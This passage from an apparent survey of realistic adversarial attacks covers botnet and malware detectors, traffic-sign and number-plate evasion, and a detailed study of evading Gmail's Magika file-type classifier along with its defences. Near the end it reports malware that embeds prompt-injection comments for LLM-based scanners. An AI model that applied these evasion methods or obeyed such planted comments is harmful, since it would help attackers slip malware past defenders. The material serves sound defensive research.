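The detectors look for traffic from botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent with each other. The unrealistic one, PGD, produced no examples that obeyed the rules. Training on PGD nevertheless gave complete protection against FENCE on all three botnets, and PGD took about an eighth of the time to produce each example. Both attacks relied most heavily on the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a model that learned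 to resist one also resisted the other. The Neris result is the most impressive. The Rbot detector's perfect score doesn't mean much because the detector was not much better than guessing on ordinary traffic.

For Windows malware, training on examples from the unrealistic attacks was almost useless. The realistic attack, AIMED, modifies actual program files and runs them in an isolated machine to check that they still work. It took about 45 seconds per example, while PGD, an unrealistic attack, took 0.002 seconds, so generating the 1,500 training examples would take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. However, using four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference.

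Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector on examples from MoEvA2, which obeyed all of the researchers' written rules. This detector caught 75.8% of AIMED's files, slightly fewer than a detector with no adversarial training. MoEvA2 had mostly changed features that record how often each byte occurs, probably because the rules for these were easy to satisfy. AIMED also changed many features that record which library functions a program imports. The written rules were correct for what they covered, but following them did not lead MoEvA2 to make AIMED's changes.

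The researchers argue that unrealistic examples help when they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones. They measured this with the cosine of the angle between the two changes, where 1 means the same direction. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for text and botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. The explanation is plausible, though three domains are not much evidence for a general rule. It also has limited use for a defender choosing a training method, because calculating the cosine requires examples of the realistic attack.

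### Distances with no common unit

Nishad and colleagues used the same limit of 0.4 on the size of a change for all five datasets. In a loan application, a change of that size might mean a higher income or a longer credit history, which could take the applicant years. In network traffic, it might mean a few extra packets. Attackers care about how much time, money or effort a change takes, and this can differ greatly between domains for changes of the same size.

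Researchers have tried to make distances comparable. For image attacks, Kang and colleagues divided a model's accuracy by the best accuracy achievable by training directly on the same attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance an attack moves an input by the distance from that input to the nearest real example of the attacker's target class. TextFooler averaged about 0.8 on this scale. AIMED averaged 42, meaning that its working malware was, on average, 42 times as far from the original file as the nearest harmless program was.

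A few extreme files may account for most of that average. The paper gives a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, which can't be right because MoEvA2's average is 0.02, so the figure presumably belongs to AIMED. Even so, a norm limit large enough to include files like these would also include a great many harmless programs, much as the limit for the digits would include other digits.

Neither scale includes the attacker's effort, the value of the payload, the patience of the people watching, or how much different errors harm the defender. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, for which losing an important email is worse than letting some spam through. Someone who knows the application has to supply all of this information.

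### What carries over between domains

A generalist can reply that all these attacks solve the same problem, which is to find

$$\underset{x' \in S}{\arg\max}\; L_\theta(x', y)$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. The method of searching $S$ can be general even if $S$ is not.

| Method | What $S$ contains | What someone who knows the domain must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues | Distorted copies of an image | The distortions, their maximum strength, and human checks that the content survives |
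| Perceptual adversarial training | Images close to the original by LPIPS | A network whose distances match human vision, and a limit based on human judgements |
| Framework of Simonetto and colleagues | Records near the original that obey written rules | The rules, and which features an attacker can change |
| *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* | Records near the original that obey written or learned rules | The rules or enough normal data to learn them, and a check that the results are possible |

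Good evidence supports the generalist's view. PGD was developed for small changes to pixels, but Kaufmann and colleagues reused it for snow and wood grain, and it was enough to protect the botnet detectors from FENCE. Nishad and colleagues moved from loans to water plants by changing only the constraints. A researcher entering a new domain can therefore start with a working optimiser and spend more time finding out what attackers can do.

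Learning a domain's constraints can be difficult. Dyrmishi and colleagues wanted more domains for their study but found few with a publicly available realistic attack. They considered adapting a general framework to other domains, but that would have required either detailed documentation of the data, which often omits the constraints, or rare expertise that they might not have had access to.

Every set in the table is also built around an existing input. For a spammer who writes new messages, $S$ would have to contain every possible message that advertises something, and none of these methods can describe that set.

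An incomplete description of $S$ is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker who knows only half of the possible changes may still find one that works, but a defender who trains on that half can remain exposed to the rest. Defenders can instead include changes that nobody could make, as PGD did for the botnet detectors. Doing so barely affected the Neris detector's performance on ordinary traffic, but for Windows malware, even a set built without regard to the rules left out the changes that mattered.

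## The argument for starting from concrete threats

Finding out what an attacker can submit usually means learning about a particular domain, so it seems sensible to start with one. Gilmer and colleagues recommended this in 2018, in a single sentence near the end of their paper. They believed that because attackers whose inputs only have to look ordinary or carry a payload "seem so domain-specific", researchers should begin by finding and solving "specific, concrete threats" in one domain, and only then try to generalize to others. For attackers who must preserve the content of a given input, they instead hoped to develop more general measures and tests.

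That sentence gives only one reason. Other parts of the paper supply more, and together they amount to roughly this argument:

1. What these attackers can submit depends on the domain, including what the payload is, who is watching and what happens to an attacker who fails.
2. A defence designed for the wrong set of inputs may add no security, and may even reduce it.
3. Studying a real system is the best way to learn which limits its attackers actually face.
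4. Researchers should therefore solve concrete threats first and generalize afterwards.

Malware and pirated boxing matches illustrate the first premise well. The clearest evidence for the second is the hardened digit classifier that failed when someone drew a line across the digit. The third premise is about how people learn, and the paper supports it mainly with short sketches of systems its authors had not studied closely.

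Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a solution to one threat is worth having for its own sake, or if several such solutions eventually turn out to have something in common. In 2018 there was good evidence that narrow solutions could be useful, but researchers could only hope that they would lead to something general.

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers that used the norm-bounded rules, but knew of no applied work under those rules that modelled the threats to a real system and tried to secure it. They asked anyone claiming a security benefit to motivate the rules with at least one real system, and to explain why that system could tolerate any loss of ordinary accuracy. They also examined whether the usual motivating examples were realistic.

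### Attacks that change nothing

One test is whether the attacker could succeed without altering anything. In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs, like those researchers use to measure accuracy, and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of ordinary inputs, the attacker needs $1/e$ attempts on average. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed had a nonzero error rate, so this attack would work on all of them unless the rules prohibited it.

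Some defences make the test-set attack easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose methods did this, and perceptual adversarial training, a later method, does it too. The best perceptually trained model is 72.6% accurate on clean photographs, so a test-set attacker would need to try about four on average to find one that the model misclassifies, compared with about nine for an undefended model.

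This attack is realistic for a troll with a folder of a thousand banned pictures. It would also suit the group of banned people who want to get any one member into a building, since they could all walk up to the cameras. It would help much less for someone who wants to post one particular picture of a former partner, because they have only one unaltered picture to try.

In a separate subsection of the paper, Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagrees with the others about how much ordinary errors matter. He argues that an academic test set may not resemble the conditions a model will face in use, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between models. The single-step attack that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ produces only one altered copy of each image, a tiny share of all possible images. That copy fools most undefended models, so an attacker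 can rely on such errors however rare they are.

Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the accuracy of an undefended and a defended model on ordinary inputs, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ their accuracy under attack. The defended model is better overall when attacks make up more than this share of inputs:

$$q^* = \frac{c_0 - c_1}{(c_0 - c_1) + (a_1 - a_0)}$$

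The paper reproduces earlier results by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which one hardened model had a break-even attack share of 7.1%, meaning that it gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on ordinary inputs. Another hardened model was never the best choice, whatever the share of attacks.

The calculation weighs the two kinds of error sensibly, but 7.1% is the right threshold only if attackers make the small pixel changes that the experiment assumed. The formula would treat a troll who submits unaltered pictures as an ordinary user rather than an attacker. Such a troll can also exploit the same error repeatedly, since a banned picture that gets through once will probably get through again. To use Goodfellow's method, a defender would have to know who attacks the system and how, which a study of a concrete threat is supposed to establish.

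### Knocking over the stop sign

Another test is whether the attacker has an easier option. Many papers on small changes mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognize it. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues did this with conspicuous stickers. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over, as vandals and the wind already do. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle.

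A self-driving car therefore has to cope with missing signs and with pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them. A sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs could easily make the car less safe.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) have since tested the sophisticated published attacks for hiding signs on real cars, using four models from leading US brands. They designed the stickers using publicly available sign detectors because manufacturers keep their own secret. The tests used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, which implies that the attack worked every time in the other two combinations. The average in the original papers was 51.6%.

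Much of the difference may come from a feature that earlier studies had not considered. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its position until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ moments, and the moments are independent, then

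$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign on each drive and remembers any sign it detects, stickers that hide a sign 90% of the time would succeed on only 12% of drives, because they must work all 20 times. A fake sign that fools the detector 10% of the time would succeed on 88% of drives, because it has to work only once. These figures assume that each chance is independent, but successive camera frames resemble each other, so the real numbers will be less extreme. Still, when Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

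These results support the advice to study real systems, because nobody could have discovered the memory by testing a sign classifier on its own. They don't show that cars are safe from such attacks, since two combinations worked perfectly and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. The memory also doesn't help when someone puts a bag over the sign, because the car never detects the sign. It may make crude fakes more effective, because the car only has to mistake a printed T-shirt for a sign once.

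### Cheques and number plates

A successful attack may also be useless if a person later notices the error and reverses it. Papernot and colleagues suggested that someone could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than the one written. Gilmer and colleagues answer that cheque fraud already exists and doesn't depend on fooling software. A bank teller who sees that the cash machine's image of the cheque doesn't match the transaction will reverse the payment sooner, so a traditional forgery that also fools the teller may be more attractive.

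Other researchers had proposed a number plate with a pattern that makes traffic cameras misread it. However, people can review the photographs, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can challenge it. Gilmer and colleagues expected attackers to make the plate unreadable to human reviewers too, for example with clear sprays that overexpose the photograph, retractable covers or fake mud.

Drivers in the UK have been doing something very similar. A "ghost plate" has a transparent film that makes the registration undetectable to cameras, according to the government announcement *crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. Road Safety GB's *"Explosive" report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* (2025) describes a parliamentary group's finding that as many as one in 15 vehicles may have modified plates that break the rules, though not all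 of these are ghost plates. In 1,000 vehicle checks using cameras that can detect ghost plates, Transport for London found illegal plates on 41% of licensed taxis. The group concluded that people could exploit the system with just cellophane, leaves or a marker pen.

A driver with a ghost plate, a license plate covered with a film that makes it unreadable to cameras, is a good example of a non-suspicious attacker. The plate still has to look normal to a police officer behind the car. The film ruins the image before any classifier receives it, so training the plate-reading software to resist small pixel changes would achieve very little.

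The police have responded with better equipment. The cameras that misread these plates use infrared, and the College of Policing describes a project in which Greater Manchester Police trains officers to use their own infrared device. Richman (2026) reports in *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* that British trials of new cameras have gone well so far.

Florida has tried heavier penalties. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) prohibit any spray, coating or cover that interferes with recording a plate, and make a knowing violation a second-degree misdemeanor. The ban is older than the current penalty. Violations were also criminal until October 2010, when the state reduced the penalty, according to FPCA's *Navigating Floridas License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025), an article from the state's police chiefs. Local broadcaster WOKV found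 that the products were still widely available after the new law.

### Defences outside the classifier

None of these measures improves the software that reads the plates. Gilmer and colleagues urge defenders to look for such measures before assuming they need a more robust classifier. A smart speaker can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which makes commands hard to hide from the owner. Apple's Face ID checks a depth map of the face as well as a picture, so a thief has to fool both checks.

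A website can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. The random lines that fooled the digit classifier worked about once in nine tries. If a site banned each user after one failed upload, an attacker using a similar method would need about nine accounts on average. Other users can report prohibited pictures that get through. Gilmer and colleagues think such policies might make it acceptable to use a fairly weak classifier. Reporting helps less when someone uploads an intimate picture of a victim, because much of the harm may happen before anyone reports it.

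The best support for this advice comes from *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), in which a team mostly from Microsoft describes what it learned from attacking the company's own systems, which had millions of users. The team included Evtimov, who had worked on the stop-sign stickers. It agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that small, carefully calculated changes were not a significant concern for deployed systems. It considered much cruder attacks more likely and just as hard to stop.

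Many of the weaknesses Evtimov and colleagues found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model had to process data it was never designed for. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these errors. Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. The researchers recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. In video, the effect of a physical attack often came and went between frames, so a sudden change in the model's answer could serve as a warning.

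They judge such defences by how much work each one adds for the attacker compared with the work of building it, the same reasoning as in the spam models where an attack has to be worth its cost. Their evidence is hard to check because they don't name the systems or report how often any attack succeeded. They also acknowledge that a separate model for rejecting invalid inputs might be just as easy to fool as the classifier it protects.

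### Misspelled spam

Gilmer and colleagues give a much more modest example of good practice. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associated with spam, and designed a filter that could handle the misspellings. One way to do this is to compare short runs of letters instead of whole words, since a misspelling such as "medicat1on" still shares seven letters in a row with "medication".

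The payload makes this attack easier to counter. The spammer can't misspell a word so badly that readers don't recognize it, and whatever helps readers recognize it can also help a filter. The spammer can still use a different word or put the advertisement in a picture. Gilmer and colleagues accept that the filter would make errors in the worst case, and note that years later nobody had built a perfect one. They value the work because the attack was common at the time and the filter dealt with it.

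### Objections to the advice

A toy problem with a clear score lets many people work on the same question and compare results. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this has been valuable, since the number of papers shows how much precise rules encourage follow-up research. A study of one company's spam filter can't offer this advantage if the company won't share its users' mail.

They reply that the score turned out to be hard to measure. Finding the worst change within a norm limit is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case, and follow-up work had overturned 18 published results. This answers only part of the objection. Search methods from the toy problem have since proved useful for artificial snow and botnet traffic, although the defences mostly haven't transferred. A field that had studied only spam might have taken much longer to develop those methods.

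In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that research on small changes can reveal something fundamental about deep networks and may help security later. The other authors don't object to such research as long as people stop presenting it as a solution to a current security problem, so they disagree with Goodfellow less than it first appears.

A more practical worry is that narrow fixes only stop attacks that developers have already seen. Evtimov and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto a road, and made a car stop or leave its lane. Developers can retrain the model on such images, but attackers will then try something else, which the team calls "whack-a-mole". They criticize general benchmarks for the same reason, since these also assume an attacker whose abilities never change.

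How much this matters depends on how much harm one successful attack does. A spam filter can learn from its mistakes because each one is a single unwanted email, but a car maker can't wait for crashes to learn from. Some narrow fixes also last longer than others. For example, a monotonic malware detector stops every attack that only adds harmless features, including ones nobody has tried yet.

Waiting for real attacks could also leave defenders unprepared for new ones. Gilmer and colleagues ask only for a "bias towards" threats that real situations suggest, and explicitly want researchers to consider future threats too. Their discussion of number plates shows that real situations can help researchers anticipate attacks. By asking what a motivated driver would do, they described something close to a ghost plate seven years before the parliamentary report. The objection is stronger for a kind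 of product that nobody has used yet, since there are no attackers to observe and it may be unclear who will be watching.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out whether their systems met the conditions that academic attacks assume. The anonymous survey included questions about whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs or see the model's outputs. They then compared the answers with the requirements of six kinds of attack, including evasion and poisoning.

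All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, which gives some support to the general threat models researchers had used. But those models often gave the attacker too much access. Black-box evasion studies tended to assume more queries than real systems would allow, and poisoning studies assumed control over too much of the training data. Companies generally either let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or gave them no access at all. Companies' data also often had fewer features than the data in academic studies.

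The survey measures attackers' opportunities but provides little evidence of how attackers use them. Participants volunteered through personal contacts, social media and online groups, so they may not be typical. Grosse and colleagues also point out that some attacks need few queries, and that real systems may have weaknesses beyond those open to the public. Their results suggest that general threat models identify real possibilities but are a poor guide to how easily any particular system could be attacked.

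### The dispute over intrusion detection

The sharpest disagreement about realism concerns network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic and alert administrators to suspected attacks. Studies such as the FENCE paper show that adding a few connections can change a detector's output. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) doubt that an outsider could carry out such attacks.

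The main argument is that an attacker can't query the detector and see its output, because alerts go to the defender's staff. The attacker also usually doesn't know which features the detector uses. Some features depend on replies from the machine under attack, which the attacker doesn't control, and altering a packet can make it invalid or harmless. An attacker with enough access to avoid these problems could find a working change by trial and error, so wouldn't need gradients, which show what changes would most affect the model's output. Other researchers have also argued that real attackers don't compute gradients.

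elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and found three approaches that might work in practice, each with drawbacks.

| Approach | What the attacker does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets from an infected computer | The traffic may become easier to detect |
| Side channels | Infers the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use and dropped packets | The signals are unreliable, and collecting them takes time and risks discovery |
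| Substitute model | Trains a copy on captured traffic and practises on it | The published attack assumed access to half of the target's training data |

One study tested whether routine retraining would help protect three detectors. Attacks that used current knowledge of the detectors badly reduced their accuracy. When the attacker's knowledge was a day old and the detectors had been retrained since, accuracy recovered to over 90%, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. This suggests that an attacker who relies on detailed knowledge of the model would have to keep that knowledge up to date. Retraining may be less of an obstacle to an attacker who adds random bytes, since this requires no knowledge of the model.

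In May 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy, in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, went on to argue that a detector may not need a dedicated defence against gradient-based attacks. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations, with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. Their preferred detector has one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Under the largest input changes they tested, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks, even after adversarial training. The small detector also trained much faster and was nearly perfect on ordinary traffic.

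The practical case for the small detector is strong because it uses fewer resources and works well, but the evidence that it is hard to attack is much weaker. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, which means that the gradients an attacker would follow are missing or uninformative. Masking can make an attack fail without removing the model's mistakes, which another method could still find. All three attacks in the study use gradients, so the results don't show whether the model is robust or these attacks just have trouble finding its mistakes.

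The adversarially trained networks were also deeper and used all 123 features, so the study doesn't show how a small network would do with adversarial training. The attacks could change each feature by up to the same limit, so the total change they could make was far larger when there were more features. A real attacker's options depend on which packets they can send.

The two papers also differ somewhat on what a defender should test. If intruders don't use gradients, resistance to gradient-based attacks is a poor reason to choose a detector. It would be more useful to pad real malicious packets with random bytes and compare how often the small and large detectors miss them. elShehaby and Matrawy leave practical attacks of this kind to future work.

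## Malware attachments in Gmail

Malware in email attachments is a concrete threat of the kind Gilmer and colleagues had in mind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked part of the system that scans Gmail attachments, tested six defences, and worked with Google's engineers to deploy the best one. Seven of the ten authors had also helped build the component they attacked.

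### Getting a file to the wrong scanner

Thorough malware scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail scans in stages. A quick check first looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If it finds none, one or more programs identify the file's type and the file goes to a scanner for that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs.

Magika is a small neural network that identifies file types. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) report in *Magika* that it reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, in blocks of 512 from the beginning, middle and end. Their version distinguishes 113 types with an average F1 score of 99%, about 12 points better than the best earlier tool. In Gmail, it sends several million files a day to scanners for Microsoft Office files that would not otherwise have examined them.

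Let $r(x)$ be the type that Magika assigns to the file $x$, and let $D_t$ be the scanner for files of type $t$. Leaving aside Gmail's other checks, the attacker wants

$$\text{any } x \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{payload}(x) = 1, \quad \text{signature}(x) = 0, \quad D_{r(x)}(x) = \text{benign}$$

where $\text{signature}(x) = 0$ means that the quick check finds nothing. Suppose the PDF scanner would catch a certain malicious PDF. If Magika labels the file as a Windows program, the PDF scanner never sees it, and the scanner that does see it specialises in something else. The attacker only has to fool Magika, which nobody had designed to resist attacks. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned of this risk themselves. Google had also published Magika as open-source software, with the same parameters that Gmail was using, so any attacker had white-box access.

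Criminals were already exploiting confusion about file types. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched security reports for polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. They found 15 attacks that used polyglots and collected 30 samples. In an earlier test, four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. Koch and colleagues think the products probably classified the files as images and never examined the Java code.

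### Why the number of changed bytes means little

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker first writes working malware without considering Gmail's filter, then alters it to get past the filter. They acknowledge that writing the malware with the filter in mind from the start might make evasion easier, but they think few people are skilled at both writing malware and evading filters. Their simulated attacker is therefore content-preserving, while a real attacker would accept any file that achieves their goal.

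This difference could matter because Magika identifies some file types more accurately than others. In tests by Fratantonio and colleagues, its F1 score rounded to 100% for PDFs and Windows programs, but was 97% for Windows batch scripts and 94% for web pages. An attacker who can put the payload in several kinds of file can choose the kind the model most often gets wrong.

The experiments measure an attack by how many bytes it changes. Nasr and colleagues explain that this measure is imperfect because malware only has to do harm, which it can still do after any number of changes. For instance, an attacker can rewrite every comment in a web page's code without changing what the visitor sees, and polymorphic viruses already change far more than that.

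Researchers still count the bytes changed because the count shows how fragile the model is and lets them compare defences. Both are fair reasons, but the count is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because once a program is choosing the changes, changing 50 bytes takes hardly more work than changing five.

### Attacks on 1,130 files

The attack adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding text that makes language models misbehave, which two of the authors, Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had helped develop. The attack uses gradients to estimate which bytes most influence Magika's output, tries replacement values, keeps the best result and repeats.

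Nasr and colleagues tested ten files of each of the 113 types. When they ignored whether the altered files still opened, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of them. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so five bytes is about 0.3% of its input, even when the file is several megabytes long.

These files probably weren't malware. They came from Magika's test set, which excluded files from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, if even one engine flagged them. Magika's developers excluded these files because malware is more likely to disguise its type, so Magika may be less accurate on real malware than on its test set. Otherwise, the exclusion shouldn't matter much for a test of file types, since a PDF's type doesn't depend on whether it is malicious.

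For an attachment to work, the recipient's computer must also recognise its type, often from a fixed sequence at the start of the file, and the program that opens the file must be able to read it. Most formats leave plenty of room for changes. They allow comments, descriptive text or extra data that the program ignores, and some have unused old fields. Nasr and colleagues estimate that in most common binary formats, an attacker can free up more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without affecting what the file does.

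They repeated the attack on seven common formats (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and Linux programs), changing only bytes of this kind. Changing thirteen bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file. Office documents needed the most changes. The rules of these formats therefore gave Magika very little protection, whereas the rules for network traffic and phishing data had stopped attacks that ignored them.

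The sample was small, since ten files of each type would make only 70. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the malware still worked, but only for the files in their Gmail demonstration, not for every format.

### One delivery, and what it needed

For that demonstration, Nasr and colleagues obtained permission from the Gmail team and sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. Gmail delivered it. The attack depended on several conditions besides fooling Magika:

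- The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it.
- They removed the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail's interface also blocks files ending in .exe before Magika sees them.
- They altered the file to fool older, rule-based tools for identifying file types as well.
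- The recipient's computer had to open a file with no extension. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, opened it correctly as a PDF.

The last condition is a serious limitation, because many computers, including most Windows PCs, use a file's extension to determine which program opens it. An attacker could ask the recipient to add the extension back, but then the message would also have to be persuasive.

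The one delivery proves that the whole attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. The 90% figures are only for fooling Magika. Gmail's other checks could only lower the rate at which malware reached an inbox, and the experiment didn't measure by how much.

### When gradients are worth computing

Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as an exception to the view that real attackers have easier options than computing gradients, which they trace partly to Gilmer and colleagues. Their case is persuasive for this system because disguising malware from a specialised scanner usually takes a lot of skilled work, while the gradient attack on Magika used a published method on a published model. They give no evidence that criminals had done the same.

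Gradients also made padding more effective at evading MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test that added padding to 1,000 malicious files MalConv had detected. None of the files evaded detection with up to 100 kilobytes of random padding, and at most 1% did with padding from harmless programs. With padding chosen using gradients, 2.6% of the files evaded detection at one kilobyte and 16.8% at ten kilobytes.

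Using gradients made a useless attack on MalConv work some of the time, but the attacker needed thousands of bytes and still succeeded much less often than with Magika. Part of the reason may be that most of what influenced MalConv was in the body of the program, which padding doesn't change. The attack on Magika could change bytes that the model was certain to read.

Malware authors have also found a use for harmless bytes that requires no mathematics. Some security tools now pass a file's text to a language model and ask whether the file is dangerous. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 malware samples that contain messages to such models, collected by the security group Cisco Talos between January 2025 and July 2026. The first was a script with a comment, addressed to AI tools, that falsely described it as only generating prime numbers. Nine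 other scripts, from at least four sources, contained the same comment word for word.

In Talos's tests, the best of these techniques got the attacker's preferred result about 35% of the time. Defenders can search for the messages, because they have to be in plain text. *GuardBreaker*, from the security company ESET, describes a Russia-aligned group that put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in its malware. The group apparently hoped the model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET doesn't say whether this worked.

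A gradient attack would have been more reliable against the old Gmail system than these comments are against language models. But anyone can copy a comment, and several groups evidently did. A gradient attack takes more expertise to develop, although someone could package it as a tool for others.

### Making Gmail's model differ from the public one

Gmail's obvious response is to stop using the published model. An attacker can then attempt a transfer attack by training substitute models and hoping that files that fool them also fool Gmail. Nasr and colleagues assume this attacker has Magika's design and training code, similar training data, and full knowledge of the defence except for its random choices and secrets.

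One substitute may have quirks that Gmail's model lacks, so a careful attacker looks for changes that fool many substitutes at once. With $N$ substitutes, the attacker solves

$$\underset{x' \in S_k(x)}{\text{maximize}} \;\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(x', y)$$

where $y$ is the true file type, $L_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th substitute, and $S_k(x)$ contains the permitted versions of the file $x$ with at most $k$ changed bytes. A change that fools all the substitutes probably exploits something common to models trained for this task.

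The simplest defence is to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new version private. The attack's success rate then fell to 35% with one substitute model and ten changed bytes. The rate rose as the attacker trained more substitutes, until the attack was nearly as effective as one on the target itself. Giving the private model a different internal structure made a single substitute even less useful, but training varied substitutes again helped the attacker.

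Next, Nasr and colleagues hid which parts of the file the private model reads. They kept the total at 1,536 bytes but moved the three segments by secret distances. Changes like these barely affect accuracy on ordinary files. An attacker with up to 4,096 substitute models, each reading slightly different parts of the file, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could use less computation by sending test files to narrow down the secret positions.

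Adversarial training can reduce a malware classifier's accuracy on ordinary files. Nasr and colleagues trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit, and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit. Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. If those files resembled the test set, a loss of two percentage points would mean two billion extra mistakes for every 100 billion files.

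The protection also ended at the ten-byte limit used in training, though nothing about an attacker's situation stops them from changing more. Attackers who did soon succeeded nearly every time. The invented spam filter that was safe only from spammers who added at most two words has the same weakness.

The fifth defence, similarity unpairing, changes the public model instead. Transfer attacks work when the same changes raise the loss of both models, in other words when their gradients point in similar directions. Google could therefore train the public model to minimise

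$$L + \lambda \, C$$

where $L$ is its ordinary loss, $C$ measures how similar its gradients are to the private model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this similarity gets. The public model stayed about as accurate as before, and attacks designed on it transferred less well. But an attacker who knew about the method could use it to produce more substitutes, and with enough of them needed far fewer changes.

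### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the file's bytes before they reach the model. It is based on AES, a standard encryption method that mixes data in several rounds using a secret key. The defender divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16, applies AES to each block, and trains the private model on the result. An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but those models learn from differently scrambled data.

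Full encryption would make the task impossible, because changing one byte of a block would make the whole block look random. Nasr and colleagues therefore use only one round of encryption. In standard AES, changing one byte affects four bytes of the block after one full round and all 16 after two. Identical blocks also produce identical output, so the output partly preserves the patterns that distinguish file types. Accuracy dropped sharply with more rounds, and it also fell when each block's scrambling depended on the previous block.

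An attacker who changed 50 bytes and used 512 substitute models, each with its own key, succeeded only 20% of the time against one round of AES. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Nasr and colleagues say it has little effect on accuracy.

They suspect that some of the remaining successes are ordinary mistakes rather than transfer, since enough random changes also fool the protected model. However, the comparison with the hidden-segment defence is not quite even, because the attacker had up to 4,096 substitutes in that experiment and 512 in this one. A larger collection might do somewhat better against the key.

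Earlier researchers had tried secret keys in image classifiers. *Sitatapatra* (2019) applies the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key becomes public. The paper suggests that a manufacturer could divide its devices into several dozen groups with different keys, so that an attack on one group would not work on the others. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) points out that a defender can replace the key by retraining the model. This looks practical for Magika, because the original model took just under a week to train on a single machine.

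Google has kept developing the public version. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published a month after the attack, describes a faster program that recognises more than 200 file types, and does not mention adversarial attacks. According to the project's page, Google's *Magika*, the program still routes files for Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing. Outsiders can no longer measure the robustness of Gmail's model by downloading Magika, because Gmail's model now differs from the public one.

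### Attackers who can test their files on Gmail

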